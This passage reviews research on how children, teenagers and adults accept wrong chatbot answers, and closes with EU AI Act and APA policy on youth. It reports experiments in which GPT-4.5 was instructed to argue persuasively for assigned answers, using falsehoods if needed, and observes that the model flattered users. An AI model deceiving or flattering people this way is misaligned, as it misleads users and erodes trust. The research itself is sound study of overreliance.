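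Questionnaires also cover things that matter little for homework. The trust scale Qiu and colleagues used includes items on whether chatbots act in one's best interest and whether using them could have negative consequences. A pupil might worry about both and still copy a date from a chatbot. One interviewee said that if they were unsure and chose B but the chatbot answered D, they would believe D. An average over 12 questions would not show this.

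Questionnaires can still be useful. Abdelghani and colleagues found that pupils with more positive attitudes to AI tended to judge prompts less well (a moderate correlation of −0.49), but they had to watch pupils use a chatbot to discover this. None of the surveys of young people's trust recorded whether anyone had accepted a wrong answer.

### Why the rates can't be lined up by age

It is tempting to put the results of these studies in order of age.

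| Study | Ages | What counted as acceptance | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 8–10 | Choosing "accept" over questioning or looking for evidence | 1 of 9 children |
| Solyst and colleagues | Middle school | Marking a wrong answer as correct on a quiz sheet | 59% of judgements |
| Abdelghani and colleagues | 14–15 | Rating a vague answer as at least partly useful | 71% of answers |
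| Puppart and Aru | 18–19 | Using a wrong answer instead of solving the puzzle | 52% of answers |

Because every row measures a different thing, the table is no evidence that children become more gullible until about 14 and then start to recover. The rows seem to show that pattern when read from top to bottom, and it would fit popular ideas about teenagers.

The same people accepted chatbot answers at very different rates depending on the question. In one of the workshop groups, 36% of the girls accepted the wrong multiplication and 79% accepted wrong instructions for adding a line break to a comment. Puppart and Aru's pupils adopted one right answer 56% of the time and a different one 86% of the time. Both differences are larger than the 19 points between the French 14-year-olds and the Estonian 18-year-olds, and age does not explain them.

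Comparing how often different age groups accept wrong answers can be misleading if the groups get different questions. Suppose that people of every age accept any answer in which they can't find a mistake. If 12-year-olds can find the mistake in 60% of the wrong answers they get, they will accept the other 40%. If 18-year-olds get harder questions and can find the mistake in only 20%, they will accept 80%. The older group will look twice as gullible, although both groups followed the same rule.

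Rejecting an answer also took more effort in Estonia, where participants who rejected ChatGPT's answer had to solve the puzzle, than in the workshop, where they only had to tick a different box. Workshop participants also had to mark whether each answer was correct, which suggested that some were wrong, a warning that homework chatbots don't give.

### The comparison nobody has made

Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, came closest to testing different ages on the same AI material. They showed 37 children aged 6 to 10 and 49 adults aged 18 to 34 the same 128 short texts and pictures, half made by AI and half by people, and asked them to say which were which. Adults were right 59% of the time, while children were right 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Children whose parents reported more device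 use at home did worse.

This is a fair comparison, but it tests a different skill from spotting wrong answers. Someone who fails to notice that a computer wrote a paragraph about the moon may still be right to believe it. The study also included no one aged 11 to 17.

No published experiment appears to have given adolescents and adults the same AI advice and compared how they used it. Rodriguez Buritica and colleagues used this design with human advice, as did Lourenco and colleagues. Claims that chatbots mislead teenagers more easily than adults, or less easily, rest on comparisons between separate studies.

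Such an experiment would need to be larger than those done so far. If scores varied as much as they did among the Estonian pupils, it would need about 130 people in each age group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of wrong answers accepted. Much of that variation arose because each pupil saw only four wrong answers, so a single decision moved their score by 25 percentage points. With 20 wrong answers each, about 60 people in each group might be enough. Participants would also need to answer before seeing the advice, and to see right answers as well as wrong ones.

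It would be harder to decide what counts as "the same advice", because identical questions would usually be easier for the adults, and giving the teenagers easier questions would change the advice. The children in Liu and colleagues' game had the relevant clues in front of them, which suggests a compromise. Researchers could invent an animal, give everyone the same page of facts about it, and have a chatbot contradict some of those facts. Nobody would know the answers in advance, though adults would still read the page faster.

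## Young adults given wrong answers by chatbots

Experiments that give people wrong chatbot answers have been larger and better controlled with adults than with schoolchildren. Many of the adults were university students aged about 21, when scores on tests of memory and mental control are near their peak. The students still accepted a great many wrong answers.

### Students and a persuasive adviser

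*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed questions with an adviser. In the first, 123 undergraduates at an American university (mean age 21.6) answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. They got 49% right, about what they would get by guessing.

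Each student then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with GPT-4.5, a language model made by OpenAI. The researchers gave the model one answer to each question and instructed it to argue for that answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. Students knew it only as "an advisor" that might not always be correct. After each conversation, they answered the question again and then saw the correct answer.

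In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the last conversation, it always argued against the student's answer to a question the student had felt unsure about. The model's answer to that question was right for about half the students.

The second experiment repeated this with 128 students (mean age 21.3) who never saw the right answers. In the third, 420 students (mean age 21.3) were randomly assigned to see the right answers or not. This time the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the model always argued for a wrong answer. About half of these students had conversations, and the others saw a one-line hint naming an answer.

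The table shows how many students switched to the model's answer in the last conversation.

| Experiment | Saw the right answers? | Last question | Model always right before | Model right half the time before | Model always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | One they were unsure of | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | No | One they were unsure of | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | One they were sure of and had right | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
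| Third | No | One they were sure of and had right | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Students who saw the right answers learned to discount a bad chatbot's advice, but not completely. In the first experiment, 61% still switched answers after seeing the model get all four earlier questions wrong. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because these students were so unsure of their first answers. Since each question had only two options, anyone who expected the model to be wrong again should have kept their own answer.

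Students who did not see the right answers treated good and bad advisers alike. In the third experiment, 48% of them gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of after advice from the always-wrong model, compared with 38% after advice from the always-right model. The difference was not significant.

In the second experiment's first conversation, which covered a question the students felt sure about, 54% of those who disagreed with the model switched to its answer when it was wrong and 88% when it was right. The students could therefore spot some bad arguments, which gave them some evidence about the model's reliability, but they were no warier of it later. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answer to a question but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

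Some of the switching was reasonable. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, because the researchers had chosen questions that many people get wrong. In the third experiment, students who saw the right answers had just learned that two answers they were sure of were wrong. If the model had been right all four times, they had good reason to trust it over their own certainty, and the researchers then had it argue for a wrong answer. Students who had seen it fail four times had no such reason, but 21% of them still switched.

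When students were unsure of a question, talking with the chatbot did not improve their answers. In the last conversation of the first experiment, they adopted 82% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 76% of its right ones, a difference that was not significant. Their accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it, while their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

The model's explanations made students much more likely to switch to its answer. In the third experiment, 42% of those who had a conversation with it switched, compared with 17% of those who saw only the hint. But a good or bad record changed reliance on hints much as it changed reliance on conversations, so students seem to have learned how far to trust a source without a conversation.

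In the mouse game described earlier, players learned from up to 60 instant results for one hint. Jones and colleagues' students saw four results, each for a different question. Many everyday uses of chatbots provide none.

### Comparing the model with human advisers

For their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited 386 American adults online, with a mean age of 36.8. Some acted as advisers and argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. The other 263 got advice from either one of these people or GPT-5, a newer model, and saw the right answer after every conversation.

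People ended up with the model's answer in 83% of conversations and with the human adviser's in 65%. These figures include conversations where the adviser supported the person's original answer. In first conversations where the adviser and the person disagreed, 83% switched to the model's answer and 50% to the human's.

A good record also increased switching to the model's answer more than switching to a human adviser's. In the last conversation, 90% of people switched to the model's answer if it had been right four times, and 55% if it had been right twice. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly.

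The human advisers were strangers who knew no more about the questions than the people they advised, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. A physics teacher might have done much better. Afterwards, 94% of the people who talked to the model guessed that it was an AI, so their expectations of AI may have affected how they responded.

People seemed better at rejecting wrong arguments from a human adviser than from the model. In the last conversation, 65% switched to the human's answer when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. The figures for the model were 78% and 63%. The gap between right and wrong answers was significant for humans and narrowly missed significance for the model, but the experiment did not establish that the two gaps differed. Human advisers did worst when arguing for a wrong answer that they believed was wrong, perhaps because most people find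 it hard to argue convincingly for something they think is false.

### Who resisted

Students in the first three experiments also filled in a questionnaire about how easily others persuade them. The best predictor of resistance was need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on it were about 4 percentage points less likely to end up with the model's answer. Seeing the right answers had a much larger effect, cutting switching to the always-wrong model from 48% to 21% in the third experiment.

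Students who rated themselves as knowing more physics, logic or probability gave more accurate first answers in those subjects, but they were no harder to persuade. They may not have known enough to refute a fluent argument against their first answers.

Conversations were more likely to end in agreement when the model's opening message flattered the student. The researchers did not vary flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

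All these models were instructed to persuade, whereas an ordinary chatbot gives wrong answers by mistake. GPT-4.5 occasionally conceded that the other answer was right, and people who had disagreed with it then almost always kept their own answers. An ordinary chatbot might concede more readily when a student objects, but that would not help a student who never objects.

### Puzzles with a chatbot on hand

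Jones and colleagues made everyone talk to the adviser. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let participants choose whether to ask, as people do in everyday life. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, in which a tempting first answer is wrong. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared beside each puzzle. Without the participants knowing, it randomly gave the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

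In the first experiment, 359 people took part through a university laboratory, 121 of them without the chatbot. The others consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including cases where they did not consult it. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves.

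The 79.8% measures agreement, so it overstates the chatbot's influence by including people who would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The published averages imply that people who had the chatbot but did not consult it solved 44% to 45% of the puzzles, about the same as people without it. Those who did consult it would therefore probably have solved roughly 46% by themselves. They solved at most 20% with wrong advice and about 93% with right advice.

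On this estimate, wrong advice led people to change a little over half of the answers they would have got right without advice, and right advice corrected nearly nine tenths of the answers they would have got wrong. People therefore had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but it was limited.

The chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Average confidence was 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

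The second experiment tested time pressure on 485 people, some in the laboratory and others online. Half had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had unlimited time. The limit lowered accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%, but both groups followed the chatbot's wrong answers about equally often (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without). Adults who ask a chatbot may therefore check its answer very little even when they have time. Nobody has run this experiment with 16-year-olds, who might do worse than adults under time pressure.

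The third experiment had 450 online participants. Half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other half. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were not just more suspicious of the chatbot in general. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, we cannot tell which of them helped.

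The money and feedback also made people better at the puzzles without the chatbot, as the table shows.

| | No money or feedback | Money and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Difference | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

Participants given money and feedback rejected more bad advice than the others did, but wrong answers still reduced their accuracy by at least as much because they had more right answers to lose.

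People who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more and followed its wrong answers more often, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often. Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking hard, had a less consistent effect. In the first experiment, people with more of it consulted the chatbot less and did better on puzzles where it was wrong, but once they had consulted it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers. Their advantage may have come mainly from trying the puzzles themselves.

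Shaw and Nave's 79.8% is well above the 52.1% of wrong answers that Puppart and Aru's Estonian pupils accepted, but the difference is weak evidence of an effect of age. The pupils saw an answer with every puzzle, whereas Shaw and Nave's figure covers only people who had chosen to ask for one.

### Fewer admissions of ignorance

Everyone in those experiments had to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people recruited online six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Web pages rarely mention such details, and the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong.

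In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the model. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. People declined just as rarely when the model's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in many search engines.

Three of the experiments also scored accuracy. Among their participants with no money at stake, access to the model cut the share of questions answered correctly from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access to the model raised these participants' average confidence from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

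Declining less often was not in itself a mistake, because someone who has never seen a film and believes that the chatbot is usually right has good reason to repeat its answer. The fall in right answers seems more worrying, because people gave up answers they would have got right alone, but many of those answers were probably guesses. For example, the researchers accepted green, brown or blue as the colour of a cartoon turtle, so someone who guessed "green" could easily be right. Replacing a guess with an answer that seems informed is reasonable unless there is cause to doubt the source.

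The three experiments that scored accuracy also tested what happens when mistakes cost money. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost by declining, so answering paid off on average only if they had more than a 50% chance of being right. In the first test of these rules, people without AI got 33% right and declined 21%, for an average loss of about 8 cents over the six questions. People with AI got 17% right and declined about 2%, for an average loss of about 38 cents.

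Payments made people more careful in some ways. They asked the model for help less often and got more answers right when they had access to it. When the researchers reminded people of the payments before every question, the share of questions that people with AI declined rose from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% among people without AI who saw the same reminders.

The model's answers were wrong by design, so the experiments measure how people respond to bad advice, not how much harm chatbots do on average. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people decline as rarely when the advice is usually right, in which case declining rarely might be the better choice.

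### Medical students

Students might resist wrong answers better in their own subject than in film trivia or trick puzzles, which involve little training. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 111 novice medical students in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions about patients, in the style of the American medical licensing exam. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, one group worked without AI, one had reliable help from a language model, and one had flawed help that sounded authoritative.

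Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly raise it. Students who saw misleading explanations also gave confidence ratings that did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. The spaceship and dot-motion experiments linked the ability to make this distinction to better use of advice.

Teng and colleagues conclude that, for students like these, misleading explanations do more harm than correct ones do good. The harm is well supported, but the trial may have been too small to detect a benefit from correct explanations. If the groups were equal in size, each had 37 students, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation.

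*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), another study of medical students who had not yet begun clinical placements, found that AI helped most when the student's own diagnosis was weakest. These students, too, did not reliably tell helpful from harmful advice.

Professional experience seems to protect people from wrong AI advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which laypeople and physicians made diagnoses with the help of AI explanations. Correct explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13%, and wrong ones lowered it by about 21%. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, and people with more clinical experience were better at resisting such advice. As with the pilots and students described earlier,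 comparing people by age alone could make this effect of experience look like an effect of age.

### Relying on a source one does not trust

Students may use chatbots heavily despite having a low opinion of them. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students aged 18 to 32 and had them compare human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students said they trusted teaching assistants more than AI but avoided asking them because they didn't want to bother them or look incompetent. They thought AI made things up and was bad at maths, but used it because it was private and always available, and one said it was the only option for a student stuck at 2 a.m.

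Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is. Pal and colleagues use "reliance" to mean turning to a source for help, so a student can rely on a chatbot in their sense without being prone to automation bias. For example, she may doubt the chatbot and check everything it tells her.

Jones and colleagues' experiments show that doubt does not always lead to checking. In the first, students who had seen the model get every question wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% had just switched to its answer. In the second, students rated the always-wrong model as mistaken more often than the always-right one, though they had switched to both models' answers equally often.

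### Do people under 25 depend on AI more?

Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) combined a survey with interviews. It found that people who used AI tools more frequently also relied on them for more of their thinking and scored lower on critical thinking. Younger participants depended more on AI than older ones and had lower critical-thinking scores. Better-educated participants scored higher, however much they used AI.

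The survey asked people how they used AI but did not test whether they accepted wrong answers. Someone who uses a chatbot for every essay but checks each fact would report heavier use than someone who asks it one medical question a year and believes the reply.

*Family-school autonomy support for children's responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* describes a survey of 589 university students and early-career workers. Those who let AI do the core thinking reported similar immediate benefits to those who used it as support while staying in charge, but they had lower motivation and thought they were learning less. *Development and validation of the AI cognitive offloading scale* found that Chinese college students who said they handed more thinking to AI also reported more dependence on it and less monitoring of their own thinking. Neither survey shows how young people compare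 with older ones.

Occupation could explain much of an age gap in dependence on AI. Suppose students average 60 on a 100-point scale of dependence and everyone else averages 40, whatever their age. If 60% of people under 25 are students and only 5% of older adults are, the younger group will average 52 and the older group 41, an 11-point gap even though age had no effect. Students have essays and problem sets, which chatbots do well, and many would use AI less after leaving university.

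Researchers can remove this difference by comparing students with students and workers with workers, but education is harder to control for. Few 20-year-olds have had time to finish a degree. A 20-year-old and a 50-year-old who both left school at 18 have the same qualifications, but the younger one may be halfway through university. Birth cohort is also a problem, since people under 25 first encountered chatbots at school or university and most older adults encountered them at work, if at all.

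Heavy AI use may weaken critical thinking, but the link between them could also arise because people who dislike thinking hard use AI more. Shaw and Nave's first experiment gives some support to the second explanation, because people who enjoyed effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less.

The experiments with wrong answers do not settle whether reliance differs by age either. Shaw and Nave planned to measure individual differences in trust, thinking style and intelligence, but not age, and Jones and colleagues do not test age in their main analyses. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, Capraro is particularly concerned about children who grow up with AI systems before they have learned to think critically, but his experiments did not test this.

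The closest thing to an age comparison is between Jones and colleagues' first and fourth experiments, which both included a group whose adviser was right half the time. In the first conversation, before anyone had seen the adviser's record, 77% of the students who disagreed with the model switched to its answer, compared with 74% of the online adults, who were about 15 years older on average. However, the two groups talked to different models, and the researchers dropped some of the questions between the experiments. The percentages are probably based on only about 20 students and 40 adults, so the comparison could have missed a true difference of 20 points in either direction.

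## Helping younger users judge AI advice

Schools can teach pupils to judge a chatbot's answers, and developers can change how the chatbot answers. Researchers have tested both approaches, usually in a single school. Lawmakers, psychologists and AI companies have written rules that treat being young as a risk in itself. They based these rules mostly on other kinds of evidence than these tests.

### Practice in checking

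Reading for a few minutes about how ChatGPT works did not make the Estonian pupils better at rejecting its mistakes. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) instead tried a two-hour workshop with pupils in grades 8 and 9 of a French middle school. Most pupils in those grades are 13 to 15.

In the workshop, pupils learned how a language model produces text and why a fluent answer can be incomplete or wrong. They discussed faulty answers as a class and then practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a ready-made prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and rewrote the prompt if necessary.

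Two days later, 76 of these pupils worked through six science problems with a chatbot. Another 40 pupils from the same school who had not attended the workshop did the same problems. The session copied Abdelghani and colleagues' earlier study, in which pupils could hardly tell precise prompts from vague ones. For each pupil, three problems came with a good suggested prompt and three with a poor one that left out information the chatbot needed.

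| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor suggested prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a good suggested prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The clearest gain was in follow-up questions. Poor prompts tended to produce vague answers, and pupils who had done the workshop were about twice as likely to ask one. Their judgements of whether the chatbot had answered correctly also depended more on the quality of the prompt, which suggests that they noticed the difference in the answers.

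The results for accepting prompts are less clear. The workshop lowered acceptance of poor prompts more than acceptance of good ones, but the difference was not significant. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how well they told good prompts from poor ones. Some pupils may simply have become more reluctant to use any ready-made prompt.

Writing a better prompt also takes skill. When pupils who had not done the workshop replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4 points out of 20 lower than when they kept it. Pupils who had done the workshop scored no lower when they replaced one. Telling untrained pupils to write their own prompts might therefore make their answers worse.

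Timetables decided which classes got the workshop, so the two groups may have differed from the start, for example in science ability. Clerc and colleagues also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, and those who came to both may have been more diligent. Their main analysis treats pupils as independent, although pupils in one class share teachers and friends. This makes the results look more certain than they are. Nobody knows whether the gains lasted beyond two days.

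The workshop taught pupils to notice incomplete answers, which is a different skill from noticing false ones. A pupil who asks for more detail may get a longer answer that is still wrong. Clerc and colleagues acknowledge that they did not teach or test fact-checking against other sources.

Pupils' performance improved after the workshop, but their opinions of AI changed little. Neither these opinions nor pupils' ratings of their own planning and checking predicted their final scores (correlations of 0.01 and 0.04). A school would therefore learn very little about how well such a course worked by asking pupils whether they felt more critical.

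### Warnings and labels

A warning is useful if it makes people more careful with bad answers than with good ones. A notice under every chatbot reply saying it may contain mistakes cannot do this directly, because it is the same for good and bad replies. It helps only if it prompts people to check the replies and they are able to do so.

Labels that mark content as AI-made have a similar limitation, since they don't show whether the content is right. China has required such labels since September 2025. A few months earlier, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, tested them on 60 pupils aged 15 to 18 at a high school in Henan province. Each pupil saw 12 AI-made items in the style of social media. Six were bot replies to people's posts, and six were images attached to news posts, half of them about real news and half about fake.

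The researchers randomly assigned pupils to see no labels, simple labels or detailed labels. The simple labels identified the account as an AI bot or the image as AI-generated. The detailed label for images added that the AI had learned from many pictures and asked readers to judge carefully. The detailed label for bots had a box explaining that a large language model wrote the replies.

Pupils trusted a bot with the simple label more than an unlabelled one and were more willing to talk to it, but they trusted news posts less when the simple label marked the image as AI-made. The detailed label made them less willing to share the news posts but did not significantly change their trust in the bots. Neither label clearly improved pupils' scores on an AI literacy questionnaire.

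In interviews, some pupils said that a label made things clearer in conversation, so they may have trusted the bot because it seemed honest about being a bot. That is a poor reason to believe its answers, because the label doesn't show how often they are right.

Chen and colleagues did not find that trust depended on whether the news was real, so the drop in trust may have affected true stories as much as false ones. The interviews suggest that pupils often mistook unlabelled AI content for human work and doubted labelled content too much. Only 54 pupils gave usable questionnaires, about 18 in each group, which is enough to detect only differences of nearly a full standard deviation or more. The finding that simple labels suit light internet users and detailed ones suit heavy users comes from even smaller subgroups and may not replicate.

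A label would be more useful if it gave information about the particular answer, such as a confidence score. However, the adults in Zonca and colleagues' study made poor use of such scores, and the Henan experiment did not show them to participants.

### Answering before asking

People who work out their own answer before looking at a chatbot's can treat a disagreement as a signal to check. How much this helps depends on how much they already know. Suppose a chatbot answers 70 of 100 two-choice questions correctly, and pupils of different ability answer the same questions first, making their mistakes independently of the chatbot's.

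| Pupil's own accuracy | Disagreements | Chatbot wrong when they disagree | Chatbot wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 30% | 30% |
| 70% | 42 | 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 34 | 79% | 5% |

The middle pupil could find 21 of the chatbot's 30 mistakes by checking only the 42 answers where they disagree. If she checked 42 answers at random instead, she would find about 13. The first pupil is guessing, so answering first doesn't help her find mistakes. In practice, hard questions tend to mislead both the pupil and the chatbot, so disagreement is a weaker sign of a mistake than in the table.

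Asking pupils to think first should therefore help most in subjects they know fairly well. Older pupils should often gain more, but a 13-year-old who is good at chess may gain more from it on a chess problem than her parents would. The prediction fits Charbit's experiment, in which extra time helped 17-year-olds with probability puzzles but did little for 12-year-olds.

People who commit to an estimate before seeing advice usually take too little of it. Answering first also does not always protect them from bad advice. All the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments answered before they talked to the chatbot, and many still gave up correct answers. A disagreement helps only if the person then checks who is right, and a fluent argument from the chatbot may persuade them before they do.

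### A tutor that holds back the answer

Developers can also design the chatbot to make users think first. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Pupils had four 90-minute maths sessions covering about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils worked on practice problems, then took a closed-book exam on very similar problems without AI.

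The school had placed pupils in classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice problems. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others had a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, which was instructed to help them solve the problem. The rest had a tutoring version of the same model, which was instructed to ask pupils for their work so far before helping, to give hints in small steps and never to give the full solution. It also had the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

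The table adds the estimated effect of each chatbot to the average score of the pupils without one.

| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutoring version | 65% | 32% |

Pupils with the plain chatbot scored much higher than the book group during practice but 17% lower, in relative terms, in the exam. Pupils with the tutoring version scored more than twice as high as the book group during practice but no higher in the exam. The tutoring version's safeguards prevented the harm, but its extra help produced no measurable gain in learning.

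Bastani and colleagues tested how often the plain chatbot was wrong by sending it the pupils' most common message, a request for the answer, ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right 51% of the time, made a reasoning mistake 42% of the time and made an arithmetic mistake 8% of the time.

The two kinds of mistake lowered practice scores by about the same amount. Pupils of this age should find arithmetic slips easier to catch, so Bastani and colleagues conclude that the pupils were mostly copying. The conversation records support this, as pupils with the plain chatbot usually just asked for the answer. Pupils with the tutoring version sent more messages, spent 13% more time with it and, over the four sessions, made more attempts of their own.

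Copying from the chatbot was a reasonable way to get marks. The practice problems counted towards pupils' final grades, and pupils with only books scored 28% on them. By the study's estimates, the plain chatbot raised the score on a problem by 36 percentage points if it never made a mistake on that problem, and by about 4.5 points less for every 10-point rise in its rate of reasoning mistakes. The benefit would have disappeared only if the chatbot reasoned wrongly about 80% of the time.

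This shows that relying on advice can be a sensible way to get better marks now without teaching pupils enough to judge advice later. The pupils who copied improved their practice scores but were less able to solve the next problem alone, and someone who can't solve a problem is less likely to spot a mistake in its solution. Copying does less harm to adults doing a task they will never repeat.

Problem-by-problem estimates, though imprecise, suggest that nearly two thirds of the exam loss would have remained even if the plain chatbot had always been right. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4 did in 2023, so pupils who use them would copy fewer errors, but they would probably learn no more by copying.

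The trial cannot separate the effects of the two main changes in the tutoring version, the teachers' solutions and the refusal to give the answer, because the same pupils got both. It also relied on staff to make sure that pupils used nothing else on the laptops, whereas a pupil at home who finds the tutor tiresome can open an ordinary chatbot. Teachers had to write material for every problem, which is realistic for a textbook chapter but not for everything a teenager might ask.

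### Feedback

The Turkish pupils who used the plain chatbot did not realise that they had learned less and done worse in the exam, and those who used the tutoring version thought they had done better when they had not. They could have corrected these impressions if they had seen the other classes' results, but pupils in ordinary schools cannot make that comparison.

To judge a chatbot's advice, users need feedback on whether it was right. The adults in Jones and colleagues' experiments who saw the correct answers became much less willing to follow a chatbot that kept getting them wrong. The tutoring version in Turkey gave pupils feedback on their own answers, but could do so reliably only because it already had the solution.

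A teacher could have a class ask a chatbot questions from the textbook and mark its replies. But a good chatbot makes few mistakes on such questions. If it is wrong once in 50 answers, a class that marks 20 has only about a one in three chance of seeing a mistake, and may end up trusting the chatbot more than before. The teacher could choose questions that chatbots often get wrong, but pupils might then conclude that chatbots are usually wrong and reject good advice. It is probably better to teach pupils which kinds of question chatbots tend to get wrong, such as those that depend on very recent events or on a detail that few web pages mention.

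Younger pupils may respond quickly to such lessons. In the word game with a robot, children aged six and seven were quicker than adults to give up on a partner that had started making mistakes. It is harder to teach them to give up only on the part that went wrong.

### Automation bias and age in the EU AI Act

None of these remedies is required, but some laws now address automation bias or age. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses both, in separate and largely unrelated articles.

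Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems and mentions automation bias by name. Companies that supply such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. In education, the high-risk category includes systems that decide admissions, assess pupils' learning or watch for cheating in exams. It does not normally include an ordinary chatbot that a pupil uses for homework help.

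The overseer will usually be an adult at work. If software marks essays, for example, Article 14 should make a teacher less likely to approve a wrong mark without reading the essay. The article makes no claim about adolescents, and it does not protect a 14-year-old who copies a chatbot's mistake, because she is not overseeing a high-risk system.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A companion app might break this rule if it used a lonely 13-year-old's attachment to it to keep her from seeing a doctor. A chatbot that told her the wrong date for the French Revolution would not break it, because it would not be exploiting a vulnerability and the harm would be slight. The article sets no age range,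 so it could also protect an 80-year-old.

The ban rests on the claim that being young or old can make a person easier to exploit. The Act cites no psychological studies, which is normal for legislation. Its preamble refers to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which entitle children to special protection whether or not research shows that teenagers are easier to mislead than adults.

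### The American Psychological Association's advisory

The American Psychological Association (APA) published a health advisory on adolescents and AI on 3 June 2025. A panel of experts wrote it, including Dorothy Espelage, who studies bullying. According to the UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel in report calling for guardrails, education* (2025), the advisory describes the effects of AI on adolescents as nuanced and complex.

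The American Psychological Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being* (2025) has recommendations for parents, teachers, lawmakers and technology companies. Its main claim about trust concerns chatbots that act like people. Gallagher's *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (2025) reports the panel's reasoning that adolescents may struggle to distinguish a chatbot's simulated empathy from human understanding, and are therefore likely to trust AI characters more and be more open to their influence. This applies most to characters that present themselves as friends or mentors. The claim does not address whether a 15-year-old is more likely than an adult to believe a wrong answer about chemistry.

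The APA's chief of psychology, Mitchell Prinstein, presented the case in more detail to a United States Senate subcommittee in September 2025. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Prinstein (2025) called the advisory's message "unequivocal": AI systems designed for adults are inappropriate for young people, who need safeguards suited to their development. He put adolescence at roughly ages 10 to 25.

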